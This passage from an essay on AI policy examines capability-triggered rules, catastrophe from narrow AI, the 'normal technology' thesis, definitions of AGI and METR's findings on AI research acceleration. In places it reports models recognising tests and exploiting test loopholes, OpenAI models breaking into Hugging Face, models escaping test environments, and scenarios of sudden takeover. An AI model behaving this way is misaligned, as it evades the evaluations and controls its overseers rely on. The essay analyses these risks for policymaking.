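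The break-even calculation can include this danger as part of the cost. If preparation brought a 1 per cent chance of lasting tyranny, counted as a loss of 500, that would add 5 to the original cost of 2. With *r* at 0.1, the threshold for *p* would rise from 2 to 7 per cent. The added risk of tyranny is large for a global surveillance system but very small for an independent laboratory that tests models.

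### Rules for a system nobody has seen

A legislature can hardly write detailed safety rules for a machine whose design nobody knows. Bostrom and colleagues avoid this problem by asking how the prospect of superintelligence should shift a government's priorities, whatever those priorities are now. For example, people who disagree about how centralised a government should be could still agree that it will need to decide faster and understand the technology better. This approach is useful for designing institutions, but they admit that somebody still has to turn it into concrete policies.

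Bengio and colleagues propose rules that take effect automatically when a system reaches certain levels of ability and relax if progress slows. People who expect general AI in three years and people who expect it in fifty could both support these rules, because they would impose little unless the ability appeared. The developer, rather than the regulator, would have to present evidence that the risk was within acceptable limits, which should be easy for a weak system and harder for a powerful one.

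The developer would still need to know what counts as safe. In Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), Russell says companies should have to prove that general AI is safe and benefits people, but admits that "safe" is hard to define precisely for AI, though fairly simple for an aircraft.

Rules that depend on a model's level of ability also need someone to measure it correctly. Bengio and colleagues accept that tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, so they want large safety margins. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could release a model without discovering a dangerous ability. A rule triggered by that ability would then not take effect.

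## The view that policy can act without settling whether AI is general

A rule that takes effect when a model gains a dangerous ability doesn't have to mention general AI. A model could trigger it by being very good at designing pathogens, even if it did nothing else well. Several groups of researchers take a similar view of AI policy as a whole, and think governments can prepare for disasters without deciding whether general AI is coming or has already arrived. Their reasons differ, and a person can accept one and reject the rest.

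### Catastrophe from specialised systems

Transformer argues that if AI abilities stay as uneven as they are now, the first society-wide harm will probably come from a specialised system rather than from AGI.

The usual example is a biological model that has learned, from scientific data alone, to predict how substances affect the body. A drug company could use it to find substances that heal and discard those that harm, and an attacker could do the reverse. The model wouldn't need to hold a conversation, make plans or understand politics, because the attacker would do all of that. The nearest real case comes from chemistry. Kasirzadeh (2024) notes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that the company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals investigated whether AI could help design toxic compounds based on the nerve agent VX, and takes the results as a sign that such tools can substantially lower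 the technical barriers.

To carry out a biological attack, an attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how, as the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). An AI system's generality probably affects how many people could manage this. An expert may lack only one ability, while a beginner would need help with most of the steps, which takes a broader system.

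In computer security, narrow superhuman tools have existed for years. A fuzzer, for example, feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and records which ones make it crash. It finds flaws on a scale no person could match, but it can do nothing else. An attacker could use such a tool to find a flaw in software that many power companies run, then attack all of them at once. The attack could even spread by itself, as the early internet worms did without any intelligence.

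But fuzzers have not caused a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this partly to defenders having the same tools and better access to their own systems. So a narrow system can be enough to cause a disaster, but whether it does also depends on who else has it and how well they use it.

A government can respond to both dangers without a theory of general intelligence. It can require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, and pay for security testing at hospitals and power stations. The risk of losing control of AI is harder to separate from the dispute over whether AI is general. Transformer accepts that this risk depends on AGI, although the break-in at Hugging Face showed that a company can briefly lose control of models that many people would not call general.

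### Four meanings of "near-term" and "long-term"

Other researchers object to the division between present and future harms. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* calls the apparent disconnect between the two a mistake. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) trace part of the confusion to people using "near-term" and "long-term" for at least four distinctions at once.

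| What varies | "Near-term" | "Long-term" |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Existing AI systems | Much more advanced systems |
| Impacts | Effects on society now | Effects far into the future |
| Certainty | Well-understood problems | Speculative ones |
| Extremity | Problems of any size | Very large ones |

Each of these is a matter of degree, and an issue can be near-term in one row and long-term in another. Suppose a government uses today's face recognition to build a surveillance system that its citizens can never remove. The technology is current, but the effect would be extreme, uncertain and very long-lasting. An official who equates "long-term" with general AI would overlook this case. It would also be a mistake to assume that general AI is always a long-term issue, since someone who expects it in three years regards it as a near-term problem.

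Prunkl and Whittlestone think that Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed more about how important and feasible it was to work on the risk now than about when superintelligence would arrive.

Clearer terms will not remove every conflict. Prunkl and Whittlestone think much of the division comes from a real tension between working on problems that are certain and those that could be extreme. A research funder with one grant to give may still have to choose between the two.

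### How ordinary harms could add up to a catastrophe

Kasirzadeh contrasts two routes to an existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. On the accumulative route, smaller disruptions build up and interact, gradually weakening institutions until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

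To illustrate the second route, Kasirzadeh imagines the world in 2040. Fabricated media have made public debate nearly impossible, household devices are easy to hack, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack disables power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and people riot because they no longer trust any source of information. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

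An obvious objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can travel quickly, but most economies recovered, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent. The scenario also depends on a coordinated attack on three continents, which would be a disaster even in a healthy society. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still have to build and test models of how such disruptions interact.

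A more modest version of the idea needs less evidence. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) ask how existing AI could make other dangers worse. An "existential risk factor", a term they borrow from the philosopher Toby Ord, is something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or weakens people's ability to respond to one. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might lead countries to build or use worse weapons.

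One of their causal paths starts with the software that chooses what people see on social media:

1. A company trains the software to keep people on its site for as long as possible. Angry and alarming posts hold attention, so the software shows more of them.
2. Users see more false and divisive material. They become more polarised, and politicians become less willing to compromise.
3. Many people stop trusting health authorities and elected governments.
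4. A pandemic much deadlier than COVID-19 begins. Too few people isolate, wear masks or accept a vaccine, and legislatures cannot agree on emergency measures.
5. The disease kills many people whom a more trusting society would have saved.

No step requires general AI, and the first is an ordinary commercial decision. But every link is uncertain, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not estimate how strong any of them is. AI is also only one cause of distrust. Suppose a pandemic would kill 10 million people in a society with normal trust, a loss of trust would raise the toll by a fifth, and recommendation software caused a tenth of that loss. The software would then be responsible for 200,000 deaths (10 million × 0.2 × 0.1). This is far from extinction, but it would easily justify some regulation.

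Some predicted harms of this kind have also not occurred. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology that many people had expected AI to manipulate elections and that this had not happened.

If the chain is roughly right, a rule that made recommendation software less divisive would help people now and reduce a severe risk later. But it would do nothing about a sudden takeover, and Kasirzadeh does not claim that it would. Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risks call for central control of advanced AI, similar to controls on nuclear weapons, while accumulating risks call for many separate bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do. Kasirzadeh recommends both, but a government still has to decide how much to spend on each, which depends on how likely it thinks a sudden takeover is.

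### Agreement on measures without agreement on reasons

People who disagree about whether AI is general can still vote for the same law. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommend what constitutional lawyers call an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. They think it suits cases where the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments adopted despite having very different ideas about the source of those rights.

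People who disagree about superintelligence can still support the same duty to report serious AI incidents. Someone worried about wrongful arrests wants police forces to report every false match, so that victims can prove a pattern. Someone worried about general AI wants laboratories to report every model that escapes its test environment, because such escapes may be early signs of something worse. One law could require both kinds of report, and one office could receive them.

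They could easily disagree about what counts as an incident. A law that covers only events that injure someone would not require a laboratory to report an escape that hurt nobody, and a law that covers only the most advanced models would not require the police to report anything. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds key limitations even in the European Union's reporting duty, and urges regulators to interpret the duty in light of its purpose so that cases like the Hugging Face break-in are reported.

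Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement of this kind can break down suddenly, because nobody has worked out its limits, and that it may end a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. They think the worst outcome would be an agreement on something as vague as "responsible AI development", which would discourage further argument without committing anyone to anything.

Salvaggio (2025) thinks the common vocabulary already favours one side. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, he writes that people who consider AGI inevitable developed this vocabulary, and that words like "safety" create only "a temporary overlap" between incompatible views. In his experience, people at AI policy meetings treat questions about corporate power as too political to raise. His objection is stronger against slogans than against a reporting law with a precise definition, since a sceptic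 can read the definition and see whether it covers the harms that matter to them.

The historical evidence for cooperation is fairly weak. Stix and Maas contrast a public quarrel over nanotechnology in 2003, which may have reduced researchers' political influence, with two successes. Biologists set shared standards for genetic engineering in 1975, and scientists helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Three cases cannot show that unity caused the successes. The missile scientists also shared a theory of nuclear deterrence, so they agreed on their reasons as well as their policy.

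### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make the more ambitious argument that governments can set aside the question of general AI because its arrival would not be a turning point. *AI as Normal Technology*, another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, presented this view in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that people will adopt AI gradually, can keep control of it, and should govern it much as they governed earlier inventions. They count technologies as important as electricity and the internet as normal.

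They distinguish four stages, each with its own delays: the invention of a method, the development of products, their adoption by people and firms, and the spread of their use through society. Electricity brought little measurable productivity gain for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their factories around production lines.

Concerns about safety slow adoption further. The software company Epic sold hospitals a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which meant that the doctor suspected an infection. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to be slow to trust new programs.

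Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The survey is more than two years old, so it is weak evidence about use today.

Their argument about control starts from a distinction between capability and power. They accept that capabilities will probably keep growing. Power is the ability to change the world, and people can limit how much of it they give a system. Engineers already know many ways to do this, such as giving a program access only to what its task requires, making its actions reversible, or installing a circuit breaker that stops it when it crosses a limit, as stock exchanges did after automated trading contributed to a crash in 2010.

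For the same reason, they doubt the story of a machine that destroys the world to make paperclips. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owner would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

They want most defences against misuse placed outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no way to determine whether the user is a marketer or a thief, so training it to refuse will either block honest people or fail to stop criminals. Email filters and secure browsers work against the thief whichever model wrote the message. They call this general approach resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They prefer it to nonproliferation, which aims to stop dangerous abilities from spreading by restricting who can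 build or obtain powerful models.

### Objections from people who expect fast progress

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, objected that AI might improve itself so quickly that past technologies would be no guide. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their newsletter that the main obstacles are outside the AI itself. Even a brilliant AI researcher, human or artificial, cannot make a clinical trial finish in a day. But they admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves that kind of self-improvement.

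METR's finding of rapid progress in the abilities that matter for AI research makes this concession more important. However, Narayanan and Kapoor's August 2026 essay on two case studies, included in their reading list *At a glance*, concludes that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. METR's failure to get useful new evaluations from models supports that conclusion. But two case studies are limited evidence in a field moving this fast.

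A second dispute concerns how far AI can surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander replied that human abilities evolved for life on the African savanna, which did not involve forecasting elections, so he saw no reason to think people are near the limit of what is possible at such tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor said this missed their point, because they count tools, including AI, as part of human ability.

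That definition makes the claim hard to refute, since any improvement in AI also improves the people who use it. A fairer test is whether the person still adds anything. In chess, as they acknowledge, a human partner can hardly do better than accept the computer's move. If the same became true of military planning or business strategy, the person would have only formal control.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the labour market but not their account of risk, and argued that AI's unpredictable new abilities justify extraordinary government action. In their reply of May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a company first. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. They also argued that restrictions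 gain little time, because publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, and that real enforcement would mean licensing models and controlling what researchers may publish. They compared such controls with the American government's attempt in the 1990s to restrict encryption, which later became the basis of online banking.

A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them to repair their systems. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, since they think testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. They also concede that the US government has done little to build resilience, which requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. Relying on resilience is therefore also a gamble, because it works only if the government becomes more competent.

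The incidents of 2026 fit badly with Mueller's plan to regulate sector by sector. They are also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. The remedies they list, such as limited access and constant monitoring, would probably have helped prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, but only if OpenAI had applied them to its internal tests.

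### Where resilience and restriction conflict

Some measures are useful whatever a government believes about general AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say that they and their opponents both support measures such as transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. Other policies meant to suit many possible futures still rely on a forecast. *Radical Optionality*, for example, recommends keeping options open, but its first assumption is that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution is a real possibility within ten years.

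On some questions the two sides want opposite things, and Narayanan and Kapoor call this tension "inescapable". Suppose a company is deciding whether to publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of a model that is excellent at finding flaws in software. Anyone with the weights can run and alter the model. Publishing them would let schools, small hospitals and local power companies test their own systems, and stop a few large firms from controlling the technology. But if such a model could escape human control, nobody could recall the copies.

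Suppose that publishing the weights would prevent $10 billion of damage from ordinary attacks, and that an uncontrollable model would do $1,000 billion of damage. If keeping the weights secret would eliminate the danger of an uncontrollable model, the company should publish only if the chance of that danger is below 1 per cent (10 ÷ 1,000). If secrecy would remove only a tenth of the danger, because rivals will soon publish something similar, the threshold rises to 10 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about restriction therefore strengthen the case for publishing, but the decision still depends on how likely the danger is.

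Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such numbers, and one of the essays on their reading list argues that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Yet a government still acts as if the chance were below the threshold when it allows weights to be published, or above it when it forbids this. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that if their view is wrong, it will be entirely wrong rather than slightly off. A government that mostly agrees with them therefore has reason to be more careful about allowing weights to be published, which it cannot undo, than about a reversible step such as paying for better email filters.

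## Whether the line between narrow and general AI still holds

In 2016, American officials asked researchers how a government could recognise that general AI was approaching. The National Science and Technology Council reported three kinds of answer. Some researchers would look for a single system that succeeded at broader and less structured tasks. Others would look for one method that replaced several, because AI then relied on separate methods for different applications. Still others thought that solving a specific technical problem would allow progress towards general AI. The problem they most often named was transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to new ones. Ten years later, people can compare these answers with real systems.

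### The 2016 signs in 2026

A single method, the transformer, now clearly handles a range of applications that previously needed several. Specialised systems are still used, such as AlphaFold for proteins, but the Council did not ask for a method that did everything.

AI systems can now also do transfer learning, at least in the form the Council described. The Council's example was a program that, having learned to translate English into Spanish, could learn much more quickly to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. An ordinary chatbot can do all three without separate training for each.

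ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, is a harder test because it tries to put models in situations unlike anything in their training data. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 0.43 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays and found that a model could see correctly what one action did and still form a false idea of how the whole game worked. The next model, GPT-5.6, passed 90 per cent on the benchmark's two earlier versions but had a mixed result on this one, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7 per cent in September. Some of that rise may reflect training on similar games, since developers knew by then what the benchmark looked like. Even so, an official who had concluded in April that models could not cope with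 unfamiliar problems would have had to reconsider by September.

AI has so far only partly succeeded at broader, less structured tasks. In 2016 the Council used driving as an example of work that nobody can describe concisely. A skilled driver may cross a double yellow line to avoid an accident, so a program that only obeyed every traffic law would not be good enough. Driverless cars now carry passengers, which shows that a machine can do one loosely defined job. Language models can do a wider range of work, though mostly work that people do on a screen.

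The Council's own milestone was a robot that could do the full range of routine housecleaning tasks as well as a person. A professional cleaner can scrub the shower, change the beds and work around the children's toys in the same morning without help. Demonstrations in 2025 fell well short of that. The company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not encountered in training, but it made mistakes. Another company, 1X, took orders for a household robot that a remote human operator could guide through chores it had not learned.

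The robot is also a poor warning sign for some dangers. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did not need physical skills such as mopping a floor, so a government that waited for this milestone would have missed that danger.

Two of the three signs have appeared, and the third has in part. The Council offered them as signs that general AI may be approaching, so they do not show that it has arrived. But they count against the "broad chasm" that the Council saw between narrow and general AI, because existing systems now occupy much of the space between the two.

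### Ways of defining and measuring generality

Judging how far across that space a system is requires a measure of generality, and people don't agree on what to measure. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it can handle, its success on material it did not see in training, and the ability to learn any task rather than perform many predefined ones. A system can be general in one sense but not in another. For example, a chatbot may answer questions on every school subject but be unable to remember a correction from the day before.

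Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the most ambitious definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They wanted a measure of machine intelligence that did not use people as the standard. Their formula is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*μ*, *π*),

where the sum runs over every environment *μ* in a set *E*. The symbols mean the following:

- *π* is the agent, the system whose intelligence someone wants to measure.
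- *μ* is an environment, anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a card game.
- *E* is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate, with the total reward in each capped at 1.
- *V*(*μ*, *π*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that would simulate it.
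- Υ(*π*) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

The term 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) gives simple environments more weight. If there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 1, 2 and 3 bits, their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent that earned the full reward in only the simplest environment would score 0.5. An agent that earned it in only the other two would score 0.375, despite succeeding in more environments.

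These weights let the formula avoid the no-free-lunch theorem, which assumes that every possible problem has equal weight. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the data is the best. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects this justification. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that such measures look neutral but depend on someone's values. For instance, someone has to decide what earns a reward.

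The formula is also a poor practical test. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, explain that it is only asymptotically computable, so a program can get closer to the answer with more time but never finish. An inspector could not use it to approve a model. The formula does show that generality can be defined precisely, as a quantity with no threshold, which partly answers the complaint that the idea is confused.

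In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a classification that is easier to use. Their grid sorts AI systems by breadth and performance, with examples from the time.

| Level of performance | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
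| Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

To count as general on the grid, a system has to reach the standard on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The grid rates performance separately from breadth, so AlphaGo's skill at Go does not make it a general system. But the grid has five levels of performance and only two of breadth, so a model that drafts contracts and writes software but cannot read a clock face must count as either narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale handles such a model better because it has six steps for generality alone.

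### Ten abilities and two scores

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each model a single score. Its 33 authors include Bengio, Eric Schmidt and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about language models. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it uses a theory of human intelligence that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. The theory divides cognition into broad abilities, and the paper assigns 10 points to each of ten of them.

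| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From spelling to understanding long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
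| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what one learns from experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts fluently and without invention | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Psychologists settled this list before anyone wanted to use it to evaluate chatbots. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a system therefore cannot pass by excelling at a few favourable tasks. The paper also points out that the definition omits autonomy and leaves open whether performing well when prompted is enough, so a model could score 100 even if it did nothing until someone typed a question.

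The mathematics score covers nothing beyond calculus. GPT-5 already had full marks, so the later models that solved open problems in physics and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem could not score higher. The scale measures how close a system comes to the abilities of a well-educated adult, so it gives little information about how far a system exceeds them.

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the models that Huang and Brockman call AGI have no official score. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expected ordinary research and engineering to close most of the remaining gap. Marcus has meanwhile moved to another standard. When Huang declared in September that AGI had arrived, Marcus replied that he had given "no evidence and no definitions". But in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*,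 Forrester complains that Marcus, who had helped to write a definition, now argues from ten requirements in a bet, several of which look more like tests for superintelligence.

### Two systems with the same average

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score could mislead. Suppose, for example, that an agency scores two systems from 0 to 100 on each of four abilities.

| System | Knowledge | Reasoning | Vision | Long-term memory | Average |
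|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Uneven | 100 | 90 | 45 | 5 | 60 |

Even and Uneven have the same average score, so by that measure they are equally general. But if a job needs a score of at least 50 in every ability it uses, Even can do any job on the list, while Uneven can do only those that rely solely on knowledge and reasoning. Uneven could answer a difficult legal question in one sitting, but it could not follow a family's case over six months, because it would retain nothing from one week to the next.

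Suppose a system becomes dangerous in the hands of an attacker once its knowledge and reasoning scores both reach 90. Uneven meets that threshold and Even falls far short of it. An agency that looked only at average scores would overestimate how useful Uneven is for casework and underestimate how dangerous it is.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to correct the first of those errors by penalising imbalance. The method uses a family of averages. For scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the average with exponent *p* is

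*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*).

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. The formula is undefined at *p* = 0, so Fourati uses the geometric mean there, which multiplies the *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. Even gets 60 for every value of *p*. Uneven gets 60 when *p* is 1, about 38 when *p* is 0 and about 16 when *p* is −1.

Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* between −1 and 1. On this measure GPT-4's score drops from 27 to 7 per cent, and GPT-5's from 58 (Fourati's figure for the ordinary average) to 24. The lower figures are closer to the models' results on some difficult reasoning benchmarks, but they depend heavily on how one treats scores of zero. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny number and gets a geometric mean of 16 per cent for GPT-5. If a zero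 counted as 1 per cent instead, it would be about 39 per cent.

The penalty is also the wrong correction for someone concerned about misuse. It lowers Uneven's score for bad memory, which an attacker could make up for by keeping notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", and give the example of feeding a model long documents because it cannot store what it learns. They think this fails for work that needs days or weeks of accumulated context. Workarounds can still be very effective, though. GPT-6 Astra scored nearly 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 once the software preserved its reasoning, so a product does not always have the weaknesses of its model.

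The profile is therefore more useful to a government than any single number, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing it. They also list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including AI that can engineer a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, AI that can attack power grids, and AI that can do all of AI research without human help.

### The claim that human-level intelligence has arrived

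*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026 by Chen, Belkin and colleagues, argues that it does. The four authors work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics. They think people have set the standard for machines too high by demanding perfection, or abilities that no single person has. They write that "we are no longer alone in the space of general intelligence" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

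By general intelligence they mean enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability, with people as the model for what counts as enough. Breadth is ability across areas such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth is strong performance within them. As Johnson explains for the University of California, they do not propose a single decisive test. They describe three tiers of evidence:

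1. At the level of the Turing test, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation.
2. At the expert level, it wins gold medals at academic olympiads, solves doctoral-level problems in several fields and reasons competently about creative and practical matters.
3. At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They hold that the leading language models meet the first two. They don't think a machine has to meet the third to be generally intelligent, since hardly any people meet it.

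In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) replied to the commentary a few days later. The commentary relies on functionalism, the view that a system which consistently behaves as if it were intelligent is intelligent. Salvaggio objects that engineers designed language models to produce exactly the signs of thought that a functionalist looks for, so using those signs to judge the models is circular. A model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, but the exam result does not show that it does.

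Salvaggio thinks models have some use, and accepts that for some work the distinction hardly matters. Code either runs or it doesn't, so a machine that behaves as if it can program is hard to tell from one that can. But he doubts that this extends to writing a study of police brutality, where the words are meant to convey what a person went through, or to consoling a lonely person. In his view the machine can supply words but cannot be present, and the user may feel comforted while becoming more isolated.

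The two sides disagree little about how models behave and more about whether the mechanism matters. Both accept that models do a wide range of things well, although Salvaggio adds that models do not value truth as a practising lawyer must. That claim is also about behaviour, and a court could check it by counting how often a model invents a precedent. Chen and colleagues think having the abilities is enough for a model to count as intelligent. Salvaggio thinks the way a model produces text is a reason not to call it intelligent, however good the text is.

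Most of the dispute, then, is about how to define intelligence. Chen and colleagues define it by what a system can do. Salvaggio describes it as an inner state that makes discernment possible, including the impulse to doubt and to resolve doubt. Both could be right about the same machine under their own definitions, so further exam results would not settle the dispute.

Governments can make many decisions without settling this question. If a model breaks into a bank through a software flaw, the bank loses the same amount whether or not the model understood what it was doing. The charge of circularity is also weak when success does not depend on resembling a person. For example, a computer that checks a proof gives the same result whether a person or a machine wrote it.

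The mechanism does matter when nobody can check the behaviour in advance. A school that hires a teacher because of an exam result assumes that people who pass such exams can usually do related things, such as explain their answers to a confused child. The same result from a language model supports fewer of these assumptions. Salvaggio's argument is therefore a good reason to test a model on the actual job before relying on it, but not to doubt that it has abilities a government needs to plan for.

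### What models can and cannot do now

Progress on long software tasks is one of the clearest signs of growing AI ability. METR measures it with a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, at which a model succeeds half the time. It put GPT-4's time horizon at about five minutes and GPT-5's, when that model came out, at a little over two hours. The time horizons of more recent models are harder to estimate. Kinniment and colleagues warn in their title that abilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure" as well as improving rapidly. One likely reason is cost, since confirming that a task takes a month requires paying skilled people to do it.

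AI research is a useful test of breadth because it combines programming, mathematics, experimental design and the interpretation of results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up this work at Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on models, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

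That estimate is quite uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind it.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's models on a combined benchmark index | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
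| The same index with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier results may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look steeper, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that help from AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the present acceleration. Taken literally, this means that without that help Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

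Outsiders cannot check much of this, and secrecy is making progress harder to monitor, as the Council foresaw. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster, and METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The acceleration is also hard to see in released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had barely changed apart from one jump with Mythos, but that this argument fails once the internal models are included.

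Another limitation of the index is that, like any average, it can rise quickly while some abilities stay the same. It is Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks into a single number, which rose from 126 for GPT-4 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

General models still do poorly on some tasks. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* gives models 50 professional tax assignments with 1,789 files of client records, and expects them to notice problems that the client has overlooked. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8 per cent of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8 per cent. Surge AI sells data to AI developers, so it benefits when models need more of it. A pass requires 95 per cent of the marks, which some human accountants might miss. Still, the assignments are desk work with documents, which a language model ought to do well.

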